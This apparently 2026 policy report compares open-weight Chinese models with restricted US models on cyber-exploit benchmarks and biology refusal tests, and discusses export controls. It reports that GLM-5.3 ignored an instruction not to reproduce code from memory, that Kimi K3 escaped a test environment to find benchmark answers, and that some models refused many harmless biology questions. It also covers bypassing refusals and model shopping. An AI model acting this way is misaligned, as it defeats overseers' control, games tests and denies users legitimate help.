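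CAISI and Anthropic agree that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at security work, and their estimates of its level are fairly compatible. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag does not imply that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in early April, just over four months before GLM-5.3. CAISI normally measures lag against a line fitted through the leading US models, and Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of such a trend. A model four months behind the line can therefore still be weaker than Mythos Preview, as CAISI's ExploitGym result also suggests. Anthropic's result is best read as showing that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and CAISI's as showing that it was slightly weaker across a wider range of work.

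### Why the ExploitBench figures look so different

Mythos Preview has at least three ExploitBench results, which are 57.2%, 21 of 41 and 56 of 410. The last is about 14%. All three can be right, because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Best US models, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the 16 capabilities | 32% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
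| Flaws, of 41, taken to a complete exploit | 0 | – | 21 | 20 on average |
| Attempts, of 410, that ended in a complete exploit | – | 50 | 56 | – |

The first row gives credit for partial progress. A model that gained control inside V8's protective sandbox on every flaw but never got out would earn 9 of the 16 capabilities. This is why GLM-5.3 can average 54.4%, or about 8.7 capabilities, yet complete only one attempt in eight.

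The row for Mythos Preview's 21 flaws counts a flaw as soon as one attempt on it succeeds, and the model had up to six. The row for attempts counts every failure as well. To see whether the two agree, suppose that each attempt has a 13.7% chance of success, as in Anthropic's September test. The chance of at least one success in six attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.137)⁶ ≈ 0.59

or about 24 of the 41 flaws. The real number should be somewhat lower, because a model succeeds repeatedly on the easy flaws and never on the hardest ones. So 21 is about what one would expect. The same sum gives GLM-5.3 about 22 flaws, or perhaps 19 or 20 after a similar reduction.

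Figures from different rows shouldn't be compared, because the method of counting can change a score severalfold. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts but on 21 of 41 flaws, or 51%. GLM-5.3's 12% is a share of attempts, while the best US models' 49% is a share of flaws (20 of 41), so the two figures don't show that the US models are four times as good. AISI and CAISI don't state how many attempts each flaw got in their test, so the US models' 20 may be more comparable to Mythos Preview's 21 than to a success rate for single attempts.

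Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws, which suggests that it is worse at this task than Mythos Preview, whether it had one attempt at each flaw or several. If it were as good as Mythos Preview was in Anthropic's test, it would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of failing on all 41 with one attempt at each, and a smaller chance with more.

The scores in the first row are not perfectly comparable either, because Z.ai ran each task in three versions and gave GLM-5.3 credit for every capability it reached in any of them. This produces a higher score than averaging the three. It may also help to explain why Mythos 5 scores 78.0% on Z.ai's page but 67% (10.75 of 16 capabilities) in Anthropic's system card. If CAISI averaged single runs for Mythos Preview, the true gap between it and GLM-5.3 is wider than the three points in the table. Anthropic's count of 50 against 56 is therefore better evidence of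 a match, because the same tester ran both models.

### Finding flaws, and attacking networks

In a test of how well models find and confirm flaws in web applications, GLM-5.3 was the only one to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The Israeli company A Security built new applications with planted flaws, so no model could remember them from its training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did no better, and most did worse.

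Each test application had only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 of them, 86% is 12, and DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5.3 is one flaw. A Security did not test any of Anthropic's models, and finding flaws in web applications requires different skills from those that made Mythos Preview unusual. The result mainly supports what other tests had suggested in the spring, that many models can find flaws and that restricting the best one does little to keep this ability scarce.

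GLM-5.3 was much less impressive in long attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover from failures. It completed three at least once. In those three, it used its initial access to reach internal services, opened alternative connections when needed and coordinated work on several machines. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress begin among closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3.

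Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 did not reliably follow instructions. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. This is a bigger concern for a defender who plans to let the model work on a company's systems than for an attacker, who may not care how the model gets in.

### The lag behind Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and released the weights about two weeks later. The lag in building exploits, as measured by ExploitBench, was therefore about 143 days, or roughly 4.7 months. Adding the usual lag of open models to Mythos Preview's lead over the trend would have given an estimate of 11 to 14 months, more than twice as long.

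For other abilities the lag was longer, or had not ended when GLM-5.3 came out. GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed one attempt in ten, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed three in ten. Irregular's results don't suggest that GLM-5.3 had closed that gap, though Irregular used different networks.

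Epoch AI's estimate is less favourable to GLM-5.3 than CAISI's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open-weight models but level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Yet Opus 4.6, a leading model of that time, completed no exploits on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, whereas GLM-5.3 completed 50. An overall index can hide such a strength because weaker results elsewhere lower the model's score. The exploit tests matter more than the index for deciding whether Anthropic's restriction had lost its purpose, though the index may be the better guide to what an attacker could do to a whole company.

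So about five months is a fair answer for the narrow ability, but no downloadable model had fully matched the restricted ones across security work by then. During those five months, Glasswing members and OpenAI's customers could use models of this class, while nobody could download one.

No such figure exists yet for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to its partners on 9 June. GLM-5.3's weights came out 80 days later and did not match it. GLM-5.3 leads Epoch AI's ranking of open-weight models, so no other model in that ranking had matched Mythos 5 either. As in April, an American rival caught up within weeks but did not release its weights. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group 17 days after Mythos 5 came out. It scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's page, and produced 216 exploits in two hours on ExploitGym, compared with 181 for Mythos 5.

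### Developers outside China

There is no good evidence that any developer outside China released a downloadable model that matched Mythos Preview in 2026. The published results of the exploit tests described above include no model from the French company Mistral, and Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at security work. Within China, the evidence of a match on ExploitBench comes from only one company's model. When Z.ai ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitGym, the model built 14 exploits in two hours, compared with 105 for GLM-5.3.

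## Biology: safeguarded in US models, less so in open ones

In biology, US developers have mostly sold their models to everyone since 2025 and blocked the narrow class of answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, whereas in computer security they kept whole models from the public. Developers in China and elsewhere have since released downloadable models that contain much of the same scientific knowledge and refuse far less often.

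### What Anthropic and OpenAI blocked

Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so the company applied the measures as a precaution, without having shown that the model had this ability. The measures include filters on requests and answers, which block detailed help with a short list of weapons-related tasks, most of them biological. Other measures protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

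OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the model "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. This too was a precaution, as OpenAI had no direct evidence that the model could give such help. One automated monitor flags conversations about biology, and a second checks whether the answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI has given later models the same rating and safeguards, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which it built for programming.

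Google was less sure that its models had reached this level. It placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical threshold but above an earlier warning threshold, and added safeguards anyway (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could help experts create new kinds of biological weapon, and judged in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 had not reached it.

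### How much the filters add

Marshall and colleagues work at SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation. They had 15 specialists write 542 questions, of which a model should refuse 398 when a member of the public asks and answer the other 144. They put each question to 52 models ten times, with no attempt to trick the model. These are some of the refusal rates for the 398 dangerous questions:

| Model | Type | Refused, first run | Refused, July 2026 |
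|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B (OpenAI) | Open-weight | 47.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open-weight | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Open-weight | 5.6% | – |

The open-weight models all refused less than half the time, but refusal rates did not split neatly between US and Chinese models. The open-weight model that refused most often was American. Three models from the French company Mistral refused only 9% to 10% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 was also among the least cautious.

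Most of the difference between open and closed models probably comes from filters outside the model, which a download does not include. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but without the ASL-3 measures. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, slightly less than Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The two Claude models differ in other ways, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. But Gemini's results also suggest that filters matter. Its refusals rose by 28 percentage points within weeks, when Google began blocking requests before the model could answer them. If Anthropic had published Opus 4's weights, the downloaded model might well have been about as permissive as GLM-5.2.

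These safeguards also block harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, more than any other model, but also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Most other models answered at least 98% of the harmless questions. Those that Claude refused were mainly on subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety, which people working on defences also need to ask about.

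LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a separate test of 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 with a concealed hazard. It reports that models refused many of the routine tasks and missed many of the hazards, because refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology.

### When open models reached the same level

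Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at a fixed level of danger, so an open-weight model becomes a concern once it matches the US models of mid-2025, even if it trails the latest ones.

The Virology Capabilities Test, the written test closest to laboratory work, asks models to work out what went wrong in an experiment. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. Other leading models outperformed 61% to 89% of them.

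A Chinese state-backed laboratory was worried about downloadable models at about the same time. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied warning levels that the lab had drawn up with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Its researchers tested 18 models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, on spotting errors in laboratory procedures, on hazardous knowledge and on refusals. They found that none crossed a "red line", but could not rule out that most belonged in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning in May. Under the lab's scheme, a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but the DeepSeek and Alibaba models were already available for download, so nobody could control their deployment.

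CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading US models in overall ability, which puts it roughly level with those of August 2025. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both came out before then, so by this measure open models caught up with them within about 11 months. The estimate covers general ability rather than biology, and would be wrong for biology if DeepSeek had removed dangerous biology from its training data. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 73.5% and GLM-5.2 at 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8. With error margins of about three points on each score, the test cannot reliably separate the three models.

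SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and security tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. OpenAI and Anthropic put strong biology safeguards on those two models.

### Three different refusal rates

SaferAI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks (work with both legitimate and harmful uses), while Marshall and colleagues found that it refused a third of their dangerous questions. These results are compatible because SaferAI set tasks a researcher might plausibly have, whereas many of the BioTIER questions concern things almost nobody needs to know for legitimate work. CAISI's security tests had shown the same pattern, with GLM-5.2 refusing mainly openly malicious requests.

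On a private set of sensitive biology questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the US models with their filters on, as users would get them, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, as someone who downloads them would. Published methods for getting around refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so its training had some effect. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a useful one.

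Weidener and colleagues appear to contradict this. They gave 19 models 15 requests that any model should refuse, five times each. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused all 75 times, as did GPT-5.5 and every Claude model in the test. Z.ai's older GLM-5 refused 73% of the time, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 9% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 refused once in 75 attempts. Some US models were far more permissive than some Chinese ones, and a model's developer predicted its refusals much better than its country of origin did.

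Kimi's perfect score doesn't show that it recognises dangerous questions, because it also refused most harmless ones. On the main test, where a third of the 141 questions are harmless, Kimi refused about 95% of the time. Even if it refused every dangerous question, it must also have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues also reached Kimi through an online service and counted blocked or empty responses as refusals, so the service may have caused some of the refusals. When CAISI ran Kimi K2.6 from its downloaded weights, the model complied with sensitive questions more often than GLM-5.2 did.

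These figures describe what people get if they simply ask, but a determined attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Training an open model to refuse can still deter someone who acts on impulse or lacks technical skill, though that person is also less likely to succeed in a laboratory.

### Why a lag buys less protection

In computer security, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix flaws, and each fix permanently protects everyone who installs it.

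Biologists with early access to an unfiltered model can't do the same, because a list of dangerous pathogens does not protect anyone from them. The fastest vaccine effort in history took 11 months, from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020 to the first authorised, fully tested vaccine that December. It drew on years of research into related viruses, and it could not begin until the virus was known. Most vaccines take far longer to develop. Vaccinating half the world against COVID-19 took roughly another year.

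Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous organisms, but this defence has grown slowly as well. Several of the largest makers agreed on a common voluntary standard in 2009. The standard has the same weakness as voluntary restraint in AI, since an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check. Disease surveillance requires laboratories, trained staff and long-term funding in many countries, and a few months' warning about a new AI model does little to help countries put these in place.

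A simple sum shows the difference. Suppose unguarded models add *r* to the yearly chance of a biological attack. A lag of *L* years avoids an added risk of about

*r* × *L*

so with a four-month lag, the world avoids a third of one year's added risk. When the open model arrives, the yearly risk rises by the full *r*. In software, defenders can use the lag to make *r* itself smaller, because attackers then find fewer flaws left to exploit. In biology, four months is too short to change *r* much. A restriction there has to last for years to serve as preparation time, or it is worth only the months of lower risk that it provides.

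That makes a short lag less valuable in biology. It is still worth having, because a pandemic could kill millions of people and even a small reduction in its probability matters a good deal.

### Is physical skill the real obstacle?

All of this assumes that better answers from a model make an attack more likely to succeed, which sceptics doubt. Growing and handling a virus takes practice, equipment and patience, and a person can fail even with perfect instructions. If the sceptics are right, tests of a model's knowledge greatly overstate the danger, and it matters little whether models refuse to answer.

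The best test of this so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, 153 novices tried a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

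This supports the sceptics, because AI made no visible difference to the outcome that matters most. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by more than two-thirds or nearly tripling them. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues' summary of the trial describes signs that AI helped with single steps but not with the whole process.

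On work done entirely at a computer, however, Zhang and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that models remove much of the knowledge barrier for beginners but leave most of the difficulty of the physical work.

The trial is particularly useful for judging open models because the AI its participants used was roughly as capable overall as the open-weight models of spring 2026. It suggests that those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 or its successors, which are more capable, could do so. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might lack only a particular piece of knowledge. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns this group.

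The commentary *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) adds that missing a real biological danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm, so waiting for certainty is itself risky. This is a good reason for a developer to add safeguards even when the evidence of danger is weak, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work when other developers leave them out.

### Whether US safeguards reduce the total risk

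A person Claude refuses can ask another model. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping", and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Adding five other models raised the total only to 388. Many of these answers may have been wrong or too vague to use, because the test counted any substantive answer. Even so, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free to download. It estimates the capability gap between open and closed models at about four months.

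Closed US models are also part of the problem. The July tests covered one leading closed model from each of four US companies, and for about 60% of the dangerous questions, at least one of the four gave an answer. Opus 4.8 answered none of them. If every Chinese model disappeared, a person could still get most of this material by trying the other three companies' chatbots, or by downloading Llama. OpenAI, Google and xAI could fix much of this without any agreement with China.

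Freely available models can also be used to justify releasing more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judges the chemical risk of a new open-weight model partly by the "wide existing availability of comparable capability". That is a fair way to measure what one release adds. But if every developer reasons this way, no single release looks dangerous, even though together the releases increase the help that anyone can get.

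The safeguards on US models still reduce the risk somewhat. They stop people who don't look beyond the chatbot they already use, and a company that monitors its service can ban a suspicious user or alert the authorities. They also cover whatever the newest closed models can do that open ones cannot. These newer abilities may matter more than the older knowledge that has already spread, since the novice trial found little overall benefit from the models of 2025. They would matter most if a US model became able to help experts create new kinds of weapon. At the current lag, filters on that model would keep the ability out of general use for about four months, or longer if developers of open models also chose to hold it back.

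## Restraint by Chinese developers and the Chinese government

Chinese developers sometimes restrain themselves. In August Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and on 23 October Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it had deliberately made worse at hacking. Both companies then published the weights, and neither gave up much.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general programming. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

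The word "absolute" sets a high threshold. The best models at security work are closed, so an open-weight model can be far more dangerous than any earlier one without being the best in the world. Moonshot's own results list OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100% on ExploitBench, so no release could extend the frontier on that test.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot also trained a version without cutting those skills. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. Most of the scores below are Moonshot's, as listed in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, but Kimi K3's two public scores are from Z.ai.

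| Model | Moonshot's in-house test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 32.2% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% | 42.4% |

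Every score in the first column is a multiple of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks. If so, the uncut version solved 19 and the released one 17. Two equally good models could easily differ by two tasks, so the test can't show whether the cuts had a large effect or almost none. The extra training clearly had a large effect, because K3 solved only 7.

This would be expected if hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, because Moonshot kept that skill.

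K3.1 Pro may be better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, 17.5 points below K3.1 Pro. Differences in method could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since Mythos 5 has scored both 67% and 78% on the same test. The ExploitGym comparison is less clear because Mythos Preview scored 17.5% in two hours, while K3.1 Pro probably had six, as Moonshot's figure for GLM-5.3 equals Z.ai's six-hour result. On the ExploitBench evidence, a Chinese company that was trying to limit its model's hacking ability released a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

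Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The licence's two special conditions are commercial. Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need an agreement before they sell the model as a service, and very large products must display its name.

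The model's size may deter more people than the licence does. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. A ChinaTalk writer estimated in July that running the equally large Kimi K3 would take about a dozen specialised processors and a couple of million dollars. A well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the hardware.

Agent Arena, an outside ranking, has since placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 real user sessions. Those sessions involved ordinary work such as programming and office tasks, so the ranking doesn't measure how well the model hacks.

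Moonshot also defended open weights on security grounds, arguing that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is a fair point, but such organisations would need the very skills Moonshot tried to remove.

### Xi's speech and checks before release

Days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Xi Jinping gave his most substantial speech on AI so far, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He praised open source and promised cooperation with other countries. He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to deal with AI's risks, and said AI must always stay under human control.

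In *Kimi and Xi*, writers for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disagreed about what the praise for openness meant. Lily Ottinger took it as reassurance for Chinese researchers who feared a crackdown. Aqib Zakaria suspected it was a message to companies that wanted to stop publishing their weights. Jordan Schneider compared it to Xi's 2017 speech in Davos, which promised openness shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea. Zakaria added that Chinese officials see little conflict between openness and safety, because they think of AI as something like the internet, which should be everywhere and well secured.

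Officials were privately less sure about openness. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

Chinese developers must register models that could influence public opinion, and regulators check them for politically unacceptable answers. ChinaTalk's writers knew of no required test for hacking or biological risks before a release. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, doubted that officials were uninformed, since the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, probably talks to the leading companies often. Ottinger gathered from conversations with Chinese researchers that companies are short of computing power and so make their models only as safe as the law requires. K3.1 Pro is a small counterexample, unless regulators privately asked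 for the cuts.

### Three forecasts for a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's writers imagined three ways in which China might handle its first model at the level of Mythos Preview. A company could release it with little interference. It could give ministries and trusted companies access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and offer the public a limited service much later. Or the state could take the full model for itself and let the company publish only a weakened version. They put these odds on them:

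| Writer | Free release | Vetted access | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Zhang | – | – | 45% |

Schneider argued for vetted access on the grounds that the benefits of publishing such a model are spread thinly, mostly as goodwill abroad, while the harms fall on a security establishment that does not want everyone to be able to hack. Zhang pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme, and thought a model would be easier to hide than a factory. Zakaria replied that the state could seize an exceptional model only if it learned of the model in time, which would probably depend on the company telling it.

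GLM-5.3 arrived within a month and came closest to the free release, although Z.ai gave selected partners access a few weeks earlier. The state did not stop the release. Officials may not have realised how close the model was to Mythos Preview, or they may have known and not minded. State control of other models is harder to rule out, since a secret model would leave little public trace.

### The draft export controls

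On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Akin sets out the details in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would ban the export of AI tools that write malicious code and keep altering it to escape detection, if the tools meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for AI tools that find software flaws and exceed a set level of performance.

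They would also need one for the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it qualifies on size alone.

Even so, the draft would do little to stop another release like GLM-5.3. It exempts AI technology that is already public. A developer could get an automatic licence to publish a model in the licensed categories. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's promise that such exports could go ahead on registration.

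The ban on malware tools is stricter, because automatic licences cover only the licensed categories. But it is unclear whether a general model that can write exploits counts as a malware tool. The exemption for public technology also applies to banned categories, so a company that put a banned tool online might break the rule once, and the rule would then no longer cover the tool.

China's draft would cover transfers of ownership and the installation of a controlled model on servers abroad. Unlike the US order of June, it would not stop foreigners from using a model through its developer's service. This fits a government that worries about losing its technology at least as much as about misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the rules on leading models as mainly about intellectual property and those on hacking tools as mainly about state security,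 though Xi has described intellectual property as part of state security.

The commerce ministry cited safety, saying that criminals or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical systems and that AI must stay under human control. Others saw the controls as a bargaining move. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler, in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), described the draft as a sign of how fragile the US-Chinese trade truce was. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that approves of the controls, argues that China is guarding its most valuable technology and gaining leverage against US limits on chips.

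The package also covers solar panels, so safety cannot explain all of it. Safety is a much better explanation for the ban on malware tools, which would protect little of China's export income.

The comment period ended on 15 November. In early December, two law firm publications, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still described the controls as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts licensing model weights to foreign users as such a transfer.

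It is less certain whether free publication counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to free publication.

ChinaTalk also points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights before then, but it doesn't seem to have hurried. The weights came 12 days after the announcement, close to the 11-day gap Moonshot had planned for K3 in July, before the draft rules existed.

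### What Chinese commentators made of Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, few Chinese commentators doubted the model's abilities. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes the mood as grudging respect, even though Anthropic bars Chinese users and some of them call Claude "anti-China AI". An opinion piece in the technology outlet GeekPark defended the restriction, arguing that publicity about the danger would push defenders to act, while a public release might cause a catastrophe. An anonymous Chinese security researcher also thought it made sense to let large companies check their systems first, because the model would let people with no expertise carry out attacks.

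Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, was more suspicious. It imagined Anthropic warning that evil nations would soon have the same ability, then offering paid protection to companies that shared its values. It also feared that companies with weaker models would fall further behind once they could no longer study or copy the best ones. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro have since made that fear look exaggerated, at least over a period of months.

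Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software as American ones, but no Chinese company was in Project Glasswing. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC concluded that Chinese organisations would have to find and repair flaws in that software themselves, and would stay exposed for longer.

This is partly right. Anyone in China can install the update when a maintainer repairs an open-source program, so Glasswing's repairs help Chinese users too. But those repairs came slowly, and members knew about flaws in their own products long before outsiders could. No one in the programme was likely to check software that only Chinese organisations use.

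Chinese officials privately worried that the US could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and resented being denied it even for ordinary purposes, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which cites Bloomberg.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security, which makes the Tulongfeng security tool, concluded that such a tool cannot remain only in American hands. From a Chinese point of view, his argument for building a Chinese equivalent is hard to rebut, but it doesn't justify publishing one. A Chinese version of Glasswing would end the American monopoly just as well, without giving the tool to people who might attack China.

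### Why a Chinese developer would hold back

Imitation explains some of this restraint. Z.ai's "trusted access" programme closely resembles earlier measures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and Moonshot's removal of risky training data resembles how OpenAI handled explicit images in DALL·E 2. Ottinger could not tell whether Chinese researchers believed in AI safety or simply knew that the rest of the world expected them to. If American companies loosened their rules and Chinese companies soon did the same, with no change in Chinese law, imitation would look like the main cause of the restraint.

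The argument that state pressure played a part rests mostly on timing. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro one week after the draft export controls appeared. It could hardly have removed the data, retrained the model and built a comparison version in a week, but it may have known about the controls in advance. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, in a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

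However, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so if officials had privately set a ceiling, it wasn't low. A leaked instruction would confirm that they had set one, and similar cuts by several companies at the same time would be nearly as conclusive.

Fear of attacks at home gives the state a strong motive for restraint. Zakaria describes Chinese state-owned companies as notoriously badly protected, and a few large apps hold data tied to people's national identity numbers. But Ottinger thought the government did not yet see a threat, because it had collected unknown software flaws for years and was used to them. Such fear should lead to early access for Chinese defenders, and Z.ai did work with Chinese security teams before it released GLM-5.3. It should also lead to limits on downloads everywhere, since foreigners can use a downloaded model to attack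 China. The draft's generous treatment of open source suggests that the fear is not yet strong.

Commercial interest best explains Moonshot's behaviour. After K3's release, the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctioning developers found to have stolen American technology. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. A company in that position gains from looking careful, particularly if it wants foreign customers.

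Moonshot also gave up little by making the cuts. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. A company might also use safety as an excuse to keep its best version for paying customers, and Schneider notes that Chinese developers have begun to close some models to make money. Safety would be a poor explanation for the cuts if Moonshot sold the uncut version to anyone who paid. Offering it only to vetted defenders would be much like what Anthropic did.

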